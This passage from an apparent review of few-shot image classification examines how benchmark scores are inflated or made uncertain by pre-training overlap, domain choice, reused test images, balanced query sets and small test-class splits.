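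Training on episodes can also make a model worse at learning new classes. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) trains an ordinary classifier first and then continues training it on episodes. During the second stage, accuracy on new images of the training classes rose while accuracy on new classes fell. This happened on mini-ImageNet, tieredImageNet and a larger dataset with 800 ImageNet training classes.

### The case for meta-training

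The high scores of Tian and colleagues' frozen network can be defended on the grounds that few-shot learning requires good features. Nobody could learn a dog breed from one photograph without already knowing which differences between dogs matter, and a model has to get that knowledge from other classes. This defense holds if the aim is to classify new images with few labels. The benchmarks are still poor tests of learning to learn, because ordinary classification gives nearly the same scores as meta-learning. Tian and colleagues say that their result doesn't negate meta-learning, which may still be preferable in areas such as reinforcement learning.

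Meta-training also has a measurable advantage in some tests. On one-shot Omniglot, Chen and colleagues' ordinary classifiers scored about 95% and their meta-learners between 97% and 99%, although all of them exceeded 99% with five support images. Chen and colleagues attribute the one-shot gap to the lack of image augmentation, which let the ordinary classifiers overfit. That can't explain the one-shot gap on birds, where every method trained with augmentation and, with an 18-layer network, Matching Networks scored 73.5% and the plain baseline 65.5%. On Omniglot and Quick Draw, CrossTransformers beat even Dumoulin and colleagues' largest fine-tuned model, which had trained on far more photographs.

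Recent work supports both explanations. The classifier that Xu, Frank and Holmes tested on Meta-Dataset in 2025 leaves the image network frozen and improves only the last step. Woerner and colleagues' 2026 transformer, by contrast, classifies text and audio after meta-training only on images, which knowledge of images alone would not explain. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) comes closest to separating the two contributions. Its model succeeds on Omniglot with layers trained only on random vectors, which suggests that a model can learn to use labels separately from learning about images.

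## How new the test classes are to the model

If good image features account for much of a few-shot score, the images used to learn those features matter. Papers call their test classes "new", which can mean three things. A class may be absent from the training split, its images may come from a domain the model wasn't trained on, or the concept may be absent from all of the model's earlier training. A dalmatian is new in the first sense to a model trained on boxers and komondors, though the photographs look much the same. A chest X-ray is new in the second sense to a model trained on photographs. The third sense is the hardest to guarantee because it depends on everything the model was trained on, including any training done before the benchmark was chosen.

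### What a class split guarantees

The standard splits of Omniglot and mini-ImageNet guarantee only that the test classes are absent from the training split. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues point out several pairs of similar classes in mini-ImageNet, including the house finch and the robin, the meerkat and the ferret, and two kinds of sailing boat. A class-disjoint split ignores these similarities, so a model can train on house finches and be tested on robins. If a designer randomly divides 100 classes into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, any given pair has about a one in four chance of having one member in the training set and the other in the test set.

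Domain-disjoint testing uses different kinds of images for training and testing, but researchers disagree about what counts as a separate domain. Woerner and colleagues trained on general object photographs, so they count mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS as in-domain tests and use birds, aircraft, paintings and medical scans as cross-domain tests. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treat mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS as two different domains. They also warn that some cross-dataset studies pair mini-ImageNet with tieredImageNet, although both come from ImageNet.

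Even a large change of domain doesn't make the concepts new to a model that had earlier training. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) holds out 20 mini-ImageNet classes from its episodes but starts from an image encoder trained on ImageNet. The paper acknowledges that the encoder's training may already have included the held-out classes.

### The value of training in the same domain

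In September 2026, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on other classes of the same dataset. They used eight datasets: mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot, three collections of Greek, Egyptian and Korean text, one of musical notation, and one of medical scans. They tested Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks under three conditions:

- **No pre-training:** the network learns only from the support set of each test episode.
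- **In-domain pre-training:** the network first trains on other classes of the test dataset, as in an ordinary benchmark.
- **Out-of-domain pre-training:** the network first trains on one of the other datasets. The reported score is an average over the possible sources.

Each experiment had 4,000 test episodes, and the researchers averaged five runs with different random seeds. Each episode had 5 or 20 classes, with 1, 5 or 10 support images per class. The table shows accuracy gains over no pre-training, in percentage points. The last row can be calculated from the others by giving every dataset equal weight.

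| Test dataset | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| mini-ImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |
| The other six | 40.6 | 28.6 | 12.0 |

Most of the benefit of pre-training remains when the domain changes, but the usual protocol gives scores that are, on average, nearly ten points higher than a user without in-domain data would get. The difference is largest for characters, symbols and medical scans.

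The difference on mini-ImageNet was small because pre-training of any kind helped little there. Out-of-domain training lost about 20% of the gain on mini-ImageNet and about 30% on the other six, a much smaller contrast than 2 points against 12. The "out-of-domain" sources for mini-ImageNet also included CIFAR-FS, another set of everyday photographs.

These figures may not apply to stronger models. The researchers resized every image to 40 × 40 pixels so that all the datasets could share one network, and they pre-trained for only 4,000 episodes, while Chen and colleagues used up to 60,000. The 40 × 40 network reached an in-domain accuracy of 62.3% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, whereas Matching Networks had scored 98.1% on a version of that test in 2016. A network this weak may depend more on familiar-looking images than a well-trained one, or it may have learned too little from them to show how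 much they can help.

Omniglot is also an exception to the general result. In 20-way 5-shot episodes, in-domain training gave 61.7%, while out-of-domain training averaged 53.8% but ranged from 45.5% with the worst source to 72.6% with the best. Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, while the Greek and Korean collections average hundreds of images per class, so a larger collection of similar material may help more than an exact match.

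### Adapting to an unfamiliar domain

Training on the support set helps more when the domain is new. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also let each pre-trained network continue training on the support set before the test. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.69 points after out-of-domain pre-training, but only 1.37 after in-domain pre-training. With one support image per class, it slightly lowered in-domain accuracy. Adaptation shrinks the in-domain advantage from 9.66 points to roughly three to seven. The range is wide because the paper's averages don't quite agree, probably because they cover different sets of experiments.

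Meta-Dataset shows the same pattern with a stronger model. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (Li, Liu and Bilen, 2021) added small extra layers to a network trained on the eight training datasets and fitted those layers to each support set. An earlier method had used the same network with a single adjustable layer at the end. Both methods averaged 80.4% on new classes from those eight datasets, so in-domain tests alone would have shown no difference between them. On the five datasets that the network had never seen, the extra layers raised the average from 70.6% to 78.1%, and accuracy on Traffic Signs rose from 63.3% to 82.8%.

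Source labels, by contrast, seem to matter little. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues pre-trained a model on unlabelled source images by treating each image as its own class, with altered copies as the support set and the original as the query. After adaptation, this gained 27.71 points over no pre-training, compared with 27.97 for ordinary labelled pre-training.

### Crops, satellites, skin and X-rays

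A common cross-domain test uses four datasets that look progressively less like everyday photographs: diseased crops (CropDisease), satellite images (EuroSAT), skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays (ChestX). In the original test, a model first trains on a source dataset such as mini-ImageNet. Many recent studies skip that stage and start from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image without a support set by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat".

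*Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both approaches. The paper's own method uses CLIP's text encoder to guide the fine-tuning of its image encoder. The figures below are for 5-way episodes, where random guessing scores 20%.

| | CropDisease | EuroSAT | ISIC | ChestX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on a source dataset (ATA) | 67.5% | 61.4% | 33.2% | 22.1% |
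| CLIP, class names only | 39.8% | 54.8% | 27.3% | 21.8% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on one image per class | 84.2% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 21.9% |
| CLIP with the method of Zhang and colleagues | 87.0% | 85.0% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| A newer model, PE-Core, with the same method | 92.6% | 86.2% | 42.2% | 23.0% |

On crop diseases, a single labelled image per class more than doubles CLIP's accuracy. Whatever CLIP had seen before, it could not reliably match these images to the disease names, so the support set gave it information it lacked. CLIP's features were still much better than the small network's.

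On chest X-rays, by contrast, no model in the table gets more than about three points above guessing, and the highest one-shot ChestX score, 24.0%, comes from a small network rather than any of the large models. Five examples per class help only slightly, and most methods still score below 29%. Papers usually summarise this test with an average over the four datasets, which hides how little progress there has been on ChestX.

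### Pre-training on large outside collections

In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined how results on the standard benchmarks change when the training data is unrestricted. They start with a network pretrained on a large dataset, train it further on episodes as a Prototypical Network, and, if the test domain is unfamiliar, fine-tune it on altered copies of each support set.

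Most of the improvement on mini-ImageNet came from the first stage, pre-training. A small vision transformer scored 49.1% on 5-way 5-shot episodes when trained only on mini-ImageNet's episodes. The same network scored 97.0% after pre-training with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures, without training on any episodes. Adding the episodes raised its score to 98.0%. In one-shot tests, a larger version reached 95.3%.

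DINO was trained on all of ImageNet-1K, so it had seen pictures of every test class, though without their labels. Hu and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because a version that started from CLIP did about as well without using ImageNet. That is fair evidence that a model doesn't need to have seen the test photographs. It doesn't show that the concepts were new, since CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, which include many photographs of dogs.

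The table lists later scores, which are higher still, alongside what each model had seen. *EfficientFSL* (Liao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) freezes a pre-trained transformer and trains a small module that draws information from its layers. *MPA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines CLIP's features with written descriptions of each class. The paper also marks which earlier methods used a public pre-trained model, and the table's first row shows the best of those that did not.

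| 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet | Training before the benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HCTransformers (2022) | No public pre-trained model | 74.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet-1K pictures without labels | 95.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 97.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | ImageNet-21K, a larger collection | 98.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | CLIP's captioned images, plus descriptions from a language model | 98.9% |

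The jump of more than 20 points is between the first two rows, where the rules about prior training change. The networks change too, so exposure to the test classes can't explain all of the jump. Liao and colleagues' results on FC100, which comes from CIFAR-100 rather than ImageNet, suggest that it explains some. Their ImageNet-1K model scored 72.6% there, 25 points below its mini-ImageNet score. Part of that drop must come from FC100's tiny images and stricter split.

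Wu and colleagues' method also depends on knowing the class names. They give each name to a language model, ask for a description of the class's appearance in several wordings, and add CLIP's encoding of the text to the support set. A model that receives the word "dalmatian" instead of a shuffled class number can use what it learned from captioned pictures of dalmatians. The 98.9% therefore measures how well a model recognises familiar classes when given their names and one picture of each.

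On Meta-Dataset, outside pre-training raises some scores but not others. Hu and colleagues, who pre-trained on outside data and then trained on the usual eight datasets, averaged 84.75% over the ten original datasets. Li and colleagues, who used no large outside collection, averaged 78.4% on the same ten.

| | Li and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| Fungi | 66.3% | 78.3% |
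| Birds | 81.1% | 92.9% |
| Aircraft | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| Quick Draw | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Omniglot | 94.9% | 91.8% |

The gains are largest on natural photographs, which resemble the pre-training images, and absent on doodles and handwriting. Hu and colleagues also used a much larger network, but a better network alone should have helped with drawings too. A bigger outside collection doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025), a fully fine-tuned CLIP averages 75.3% on Meta-Dataset, below the method that used no outside data.

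Some researchers now leave out the most obviously compromised test, ImageNet. Xu and colleagues dropped it from their version of Meta-Dataset because most ready-made networks had trained on all 1,000 of its classes. Hu and colleagues note that Birds, Aircraft and MSCOCO also share classes with ImageNet, so dropping ImageNet removes only part of the overlap.

### Making CLIP forget the test classes

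Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain CLIP without the test classes, because its training data are not public. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to remove the classes from the trained model, a procedure known as unlearning. They did this separately for seven datasets, including datasets of dogs, cars, flowers, birds and aircraft.

Their method estimates how much each of CLIP's parameters matters for the classes to forget and for a set of other classes to retain. The measure of importance, $F$, is the Fisher information, which reflects how sharply the error responds to a change in the parameter. If a parameter matters much more for the forgotten classes, the method multiplies it by

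$$\beta = \min\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_{\text{retain}}}{F_{\text{forget}}},\ 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls the strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a parameter that matters ten times as much for birds as for everything else shrinks to a tenth of its size. Parameters that serve both purposes stay as they were.

The researchers then applied 13 existing few-shot methods, and one of their own, to the original and the altered CLIP. One of the 13, CoOp, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns a better prompt to put around the class names. Averaged over the seven datasets and 1 to 16 examples per class, CoOp's accuracy fell from 71.4% with the original CLIP to 15.3% with the altered one. The 13 methods lost about 55 points on average. These tests are harder than 5-way episodes because the model normally chooses among all the classes in a dataset, 200 in the case of the birds.

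Taken at face value, most of what these methods score on familiar datasets comes from CLIP's memory of the classes. That reading depends on unlearning having removed the right things, and Kravets and colleagues checked this in several ways:

1. They tested the altered CLIP on five other datasets, covering food, textures, scenes, satellite images and plant diseases. Accuracy there fell by only about 0.6 to 3.2 points.
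2. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all the dogs, birds or vehicles, and compared them with models that had trained on everything and then unlearned the same classes.
3. They ran membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular image was in a model's training data. They report good results but give no figures.

The second check is the most informative. The table gives average accuracy for CoOp and for SEPRES, the researchers' own method.

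| Classes removed | CoOp, never trained on them | CoOp, unlearned | SEPRES, never trained on them | SEPRES, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 2.6% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Birds | 1.9% | 4.7% | 17.5% | 34.7% |
| Vehicles | 4.3% | 5.6% | 19.9% | 24.2% |

Kravets and colleagues conclude that unlearning classes has much the same effect as never having seen them. CoOp's results in the two conditions are close, but both are so low that they could hardly differ much. In every case, SEPRES did better after unlearning than with a model that had never seen the classes, and on birds it did twice as well. Some knowledge of birds evidently survived unlearning, and SEPRES could recover it. Its result on the full-sized CLIP, a fall from 75.4% to only 56%, may therefore overstate how well it learns truly new classes.

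The opposite objection is that unlearning may remove more than knowledge of the classes. A model tested on a new species of bird would normally have been trained on other birds, and so would have features for beaks and plumage. Unlearning 200 species at once probably weakens those features too. Accuracy on food and satellite images wouldn't reveal the damage, and neither would comparison with the models never trained on any birds, because they lack the same features.

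CoOp's design may explain another part of its collapse. It can change the words around a class name but has no adjustable parameters specific to each class. If unlearning has scrambled CLIP's representation of the word "dalmatian", CoOp has little means of repairing it, even if the image features still separate dalmatians from other dogs. SEPRES adds a trainable vector for each class to an existing method that scored 21.5% after unlearning. The modified method averaged 56%, and reached 76.9% with 16 examples per class. The support images therefore still contained usable information, and the 15.3% is partly due to CoOp's design. The experiment shows convincingly that CoOp relies on what CLIP has already learned, but it is a much less reliable estimate of how CoOp would do on a class that CLIP had never been trained on.

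### Whether earlier exposure should count against a score

Hu and colleagues accept that overlap between pre-training and test classes breaks the rules of few-shot learning as meta-learning researchers define it, but argue that the overlap doesn't matter if the aim is to measure how well a system builds a classifier from a few labels. Anyone with a practical problem can download a pre-trained network, and a test that withholds it would understate what that person can achieve. Hu and colleagues also consider overlap almost unavoidable in large-scale experiments.

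They propose letting researchers choose any pre-training data and network, provided they report both clearly, and judging a few-shot method by how much it improves on simple baselines that use the same network. Such comparisons can change how methods rank. MetaOptNet and another advanced meta-learner had beaten Prototypical Networks when all three used small networks. When all three used the same DINO features, Prototypical Networks scored 93.1% on one-shot mini-ImageNet, compared with 92.2% for MetaOptNet and 92.0% for the other meta-learner.

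This defence works for a user whose classes are rare in their own files but common on the internet. Kravets and colleagues give the example of sorting the latest styles of dress, which CLIP already knows about. They contrast this with emerging diseases and new kinds of harmful AI-generated content, which no existing model can have seen. A score on dogs or flowers is little help in predicting performance on those classes, however few labels the test allows. The less encouraging one-shot results on chest X-rays are a better guide.

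## How far a reported accuracy can be trusted

Papers usually print a margin after a few-shot score, as in Snell and colleagues' 49.4% ± 0.8 on one-shot mini-ImageNet. The margin estimates how far the average would move if the same trained model classified new episodes sampled from the same test images. It doesn't show that the method's true accuracy lies within 0.8 points of 49.4%.

### What the plus-or-minus figure covers

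The calculation needs only the accuracy on each episode. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those accuracies and $T$ is the number of episodes, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose a model averages 60% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points across episodes. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 13.7 / √600, or about 1.1 points, over 600 episodes and less than 0.3 points over 10,000.

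Only a small part of the 13.7 points comes from having few queries. Classifying 75 images with a 60% chance of success on each would give a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Most of the rest comes from real differences between episodes, because some sets of five classes are easier to separate than others and some support photographs are poor examples of their class.

Running more episodes shrinks the margin of error but adds no new test data. mini-ImageNet's test split has 12,000 images, while 600 five-way, five-shot episodes with 15 queries per class need 60,000, so the sampler uses each image about five times on average. With 10,000 episodes, that rises to about 83 times. All the images come from 20 classes, and often a single trained network classifies them. Training with another random seed, or using the other mini-ImageNet split, could move the score by more than the margin. A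 narrow margin also doesn't rule out a fault like the unshuffled Traffic Signs images.

### Reused images and paired comparisons

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, measured how reusing images affects the margin of error. They call the usual margin "closed" because it applies only to one fixed collection of images. For their "open" margin, they sample images without replacement until the test set runs out. The table gives 5-way 5-shot results on parts of Meta-Dataset for a logistic regression on CLIP features.

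| | Test images | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.6% ± 0.52 | 84.0% ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8% ± 0.85 | 69.9% ± 5.59 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.6% ± 0.49 | 91.0% ± 0.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 83.0% ± 0.87 | 77.0% ± 0.92 |
| Quick Draw | 7.7 million | 75.8% ± 0.66 | 75.5% ± 0.36 |

On Textures the open margin is almost nine times as wide, because 840 images fill at most eight tasks of 100 images. On Quick Draw it is narrower than the closed one, because millions of images allow far more than the usual 600 tasks. Across nine datasets, open margins are about four times as wide on average. (The paper gives a ratio of 3.8 but states it the wrong way round.)

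Open margins also leave out some sources of uncertainty. The tasks used to compute them don't repeat images but can repeat classes, and Textures has only seven test classes for its eight tasks. The average on Traffic Signs also falls by six points between the two samplers, far more than either margin. The samplers probably draw different mixtures of tasks, since small classes run out first when images aren't put back.

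With margins this wide, many comparisons between methods become inconclusive. A paired test recovers some of the lost precision. The researcher runs both methods on the same episodes, subtracts one accuracy from the other in each episode, and calculates the margin for the differences. A hard episode lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels. If both methods have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their accuracies have correlation $\rho$, the differences have standard deviation

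$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies on Traffic Signs. If $\sigma$ is 13.7, the margin on the difference over 600 shared episodes is about 0.9 points. It would be about 1.6 points if each method ran on its own random episodes. Many readers check whether the two printed margins overlap, which they do unless the gap exceeds 2.2 points. So a real lead of 1.5 points can look inconclusive in a table even though a paired analysis of the same episodes would establish it.

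In 135 comparisons between six combinations of network and classifier, checking open margins for overlap found a significant difference in 57, and paired tests found one in 94. The usual closed margins had found one in 114, but the paired tests failed to confirm 12 of those and also reversed one result. On Traffic Signs, the closed margins put a fine-tuned DINO network significantly ahead of a nearest-average classifier on CLIP features, while the paired test put it significantly behind. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that this set of images favours one method. The change in the mixture of tasks could also explain the reversal, since the fine-tuned network's average fell from 84.2% to 74.9%.

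### The luck of twenty test classes

Neither kind of margin accounts for the designers' choice of test classes. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) estimated how much this choice matters by comparing a Prototypical Network with a version of MetaOptNet on a pool of 120 ImageNet classes, where the true gap was 0.5 points. They drew 100 random test splits of 20 classes each from the pool and ran 20,000 episodes on each split to make the ordinary margin very small.

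The worse method won on 15 of the 100 splits. On another 25, the better method's measured lead was more than a full point, at least twice its true size. With a pool of 552 classes, the worse method won 20% of the time, and still won 10% of the time when the true gap was one point. When the splits had 160 test classes, the same number as tieredImageNet, the worse method never won. mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100 each have 20 test classes, so a half-point lead on any of them is weak evidence, however many episodes were used to measure it.

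Using validation classes to choose which saved version of a model to test adds more chance to the result. For each of the four methods that Setlur and colleagues tried on FC100, the version chosen this way scored between 0.7 and 1.2 points lower than the version that did best on the test classes. Differences between methods are often no larger than this. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because choosing a version by its test score would be unfair.

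### Query sets with equal numbers of every class

The rules for building episodes can also favour one kind of method. Inductive methods classify each query separately, while transductive methods use all of an episode's unlabelled queries together. This can help a great deal in one-shot episodes, where only five images may have labels but another 75 unlabelled ones can be used to work out how the images group.

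However, a standard query set contains exactly 15 images of each class, and some transductive methods exploit this. PT-MAP, which held the best published scores on several benchmarks, forces its predictions to give every class an equal share of the queries. If it is inclined to call 25 photographs malamutes, it must move ten of them to other classes, and in a balanced episode at least ten of the 25 really do belong elsewhere. Someone sorting a new batch of photographs has no such guarantee. TIM, another transductive method, builds in the same assumption more gently. It rewards a high entropy of the predicted class shares $\hat{p}$, and

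$$H(\hat{p}) = \log N - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{p}\,\|\,u)$$

where $u$ gives each of the $N$ classes an equal share. The reward is therefore largest when the predictions are perfectly balanced.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) let the number of queries vary between classes. They kept 75 queries per episode but drew the class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution. With their settings, a class still averages 15 queries, with a standard deviation of about nine. The table gives 5-way accuracy on mini-ImageNet with an 18-layer network. SimpleShot, the inductive method in the first row, assigns each query to the class with the nearest average.

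| | 1-shot, balanced | 1-shot, uneven | 5-shot, balanced | 5-shot, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | about 63% | 63.0% | about 80% | 80.1% |
| PT-MAP | 76.9% | 60.1% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM | 71.8% | 67.3% | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1% | 65.4% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| BD-CSPN | 69.4% | 67.0% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| MAML | 51.4% | 47.6% | 69.5% | 64.5% |

In one-shot episodes, PT-MAP goes from about 14 points ahead of SimpleShot to three behind. TIM lost less, but only after Veilleux and colleagues reduced the weight on its balancing term. Without that adjustment, it lost up to 20 points. MAML is in the table because its usual implementation rescales the network's internal values using averages over the query set. Its published scores are therefore partly transductive, so comparing them with those of purely inductive methods is a little unfair.

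Transductive methods keep an advantage even when the query classes are unbalanced. In one-shot episodes, TIM and BD-CSPN still beat SimpleShot by at least four points. With five support images per class, most of the advantage disappears, although a version of TIM that tolerates uneven predictions reached 82.5%. *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) points out that standard query sets also make the task easier by being small, with fewer than 100 images, typically from five classes. Seven leading transductive methods lost accuracy in its more demanding setting.

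### Uneven support sets

Meta-Dataset varies the number of support images per class along with much else. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (2021) isolates the effect of varying that number. It trains methods on ordinary 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet episodes and tests them on episodes where each class has a random number of support images, from one to nine. The average stays at five, and the query sets stay balanced. In the last column, the researchers evened out the classes by duplicating support images and altering the copies.

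| | Five per class | One to nine per class | One to nine, evened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 66.4% | 49.3% | 62.9% |
| Proto-MAML | 65.9% | 55.7% | 62.2% |
| Relation Networks | 64.8% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Prototypical Networks | 64.4% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Matching Networks | 62.3% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| MAML | 61.8% | 50.8% | 58.2% |

Baseline++, the ordinary classifier that did well for Chen and colleagues, ranks first of 11 models on balanced support sets and second to last on uneven ones. Methods that fit a classifier to the support set by gradient descent lose the most accuracy on uneven sets, probably because a class with nine images contributes nine times as much to the error as a class with one. Accuracy can fall even when the support set has more images. With nine images in each of four classes and one in the fifth, the models averaged five points lower than with five in every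 class, despite having 12 more images in total.

The reversal is less alarming given the last column, where duplicating images puts Baseline++ back in first place. The low score in the middle column therefore reflects how people usually run Baseline++. Duplicating images takes little effort, so a user who notices the imbalance can easily recover most of the loss.

### New tasks from familiar classes

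A different pool of test tasks can change the ranking too. Much meta-learning theory assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. Setlur and colleagues point out that a class split breaks this assumption, because no test task could have appeared in training. Even a test on images from the training domain is therefore "out-of-distribution" in their sense.

The assumption holds for some uses. Their examples are a phone that adapts to a new user's handwriting, where the characters stay the same, and a shop that learns a new customer's taste in shoes. They built a shoe test from the Zappos dataset, where each task is to recognise shoes with a particular pair of attributes. An in-distribution test draws its pairs from the same pool as training. The table gives five-shot accuracy for 2-way shoe tasks and 5-way mini-ImageNet tasks.

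| | Shoes, same pool of attributes | Shoes, new attributes | mini-ImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 86.6% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 85.6% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 85.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| MAML, approximate gradients | 80.1% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

The top three methods rank in the opposite order on mini-ImageNet. The table alone is poor evidence that the pool of tasks causes this reversal, because Prototypical Networks also rank first on shoes with new attributes. The reversal could simply come from the difference between shoes and ImageNet photographs.

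Setlur and colleagues ruled that out with a second experiment. They found about 700 unused ImageNet photographs for each of mini-ImageNet's 64 training classes and built new tasks from them. On these tasks, the same trained models ranked as they had on the shoes, with Prototypical Networks first. Two methods based on ordinary classifier training had beaten every meta-learner on new classes, but they did not beat the best meta-learner here.

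The same experiment helps settle whether training episodes should match the test. Training Prototypical Networks on episodes with more classes than the test uses, as Snell and colleagues advise, improved accuracy on new classes but reduced it on new tasks built from the training classes. Matching seems to help when the test tasks come from the training pool. But a model can do well on those tasks by using what it learned about the training classes, so they are a weaker test of how it would handle a species it has never seen.

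### Accuracy on one user's task

Someone with a single task needs to know how much accuracy varies between tasks, as well as the average. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 13.7 points, about one task in six scores below 46%. Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) note in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a recommendation service can tolerate this variation because a few badly served users do little harm overall. In medicine, a task might be detecting one disease, and a bad result would mean systematically misdiagnosing patients.

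Benchmark queries are labelled, so researchers can see which tasks a model did badly on. A real user has only the support set and must use it both to train the model and to estimate its accuracy. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested the standard ways of making this estimate on 5-way 5-shot tasks. The best was five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the support images, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every image has been tested. For Prototypical Networks on mini-ImageNet, its estimates averaged 64.0%, close to the true average of 66.1%, but on individual tasks they were off by an average of nine percentage points. Even the best combination of few-shot method and estimator came within ten points of the true accuracy on only about half the tasks.

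Much of this error is probably unavoidable. Cross-validation on 25 images yields 25 right-or-wrong answers, and at 66% accuracy, chance alone would make the estimate wrong by about 7.5 points on average. Dividing the images more cleverly can't remove that error. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest using outside information, such as the method's performance on earlier tasks.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one image at a time, did much worse, estimating MAML's accuracy at 17.4% when the true figure was 59.8%. Removing one image makes the support set uneven, with four examples in that image's class and five in every other, so the test image always belongs to the smallest class.

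These estimates are also poor guides to which method to use. Their rankings of five methods correlated with the true rankings at no more than about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. On mini-ImageNet, picking a method for each task with the most successful estimator gave 64.3% accuracy, while using Prototypical Networks every time gave 66.1%. Choosing the best method for each task would have given 71.4%.

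### Fixing the evaluation episodes

Some of the uncertainty in comparing methods is easy to remove by testing them all on the same episodes. *RepICL* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose evaluation episodes are fixed in advance. It pairs 59 text, image and audio datasets with 62 pre-trained networks to make 1,218 combinations, each with 1,000 stored episodes. Every method receives the same support examples, queries and label numbers. Fixing the label numbers matters for methods such as MAML, whose accuracy on an episode can change when the sampler renumbers the classes.

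Evaluating methods on the same episodes makes paired tests possible. Liu and colleagues also group the results by dataset when they test for significance, because results from dozens of networks on one dataset aren't independent. Their method, a transformer that learns from the support set in context, beat logistic regression in all 12 of the benchmark's settings. The leads were only 0.3 to 1.3 points, but 10 of the 12 were statistically significant.

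Storing the episodes doesn't make them more representative. One test dataset, of Amazon reviews, has five classes, so all 1,000 of its episodes use the same five. Another has 1,000 bird recordings, and its episodes use each recording about 75 times on average. Every query set is balanced, including those for the transductive methods, and every episode is 5-way 5-shot. Liu and colleagues trained each version of their model once per data split, with a single random seed, so their paired tests can't show whether a half-point lead would recur in a second training run.
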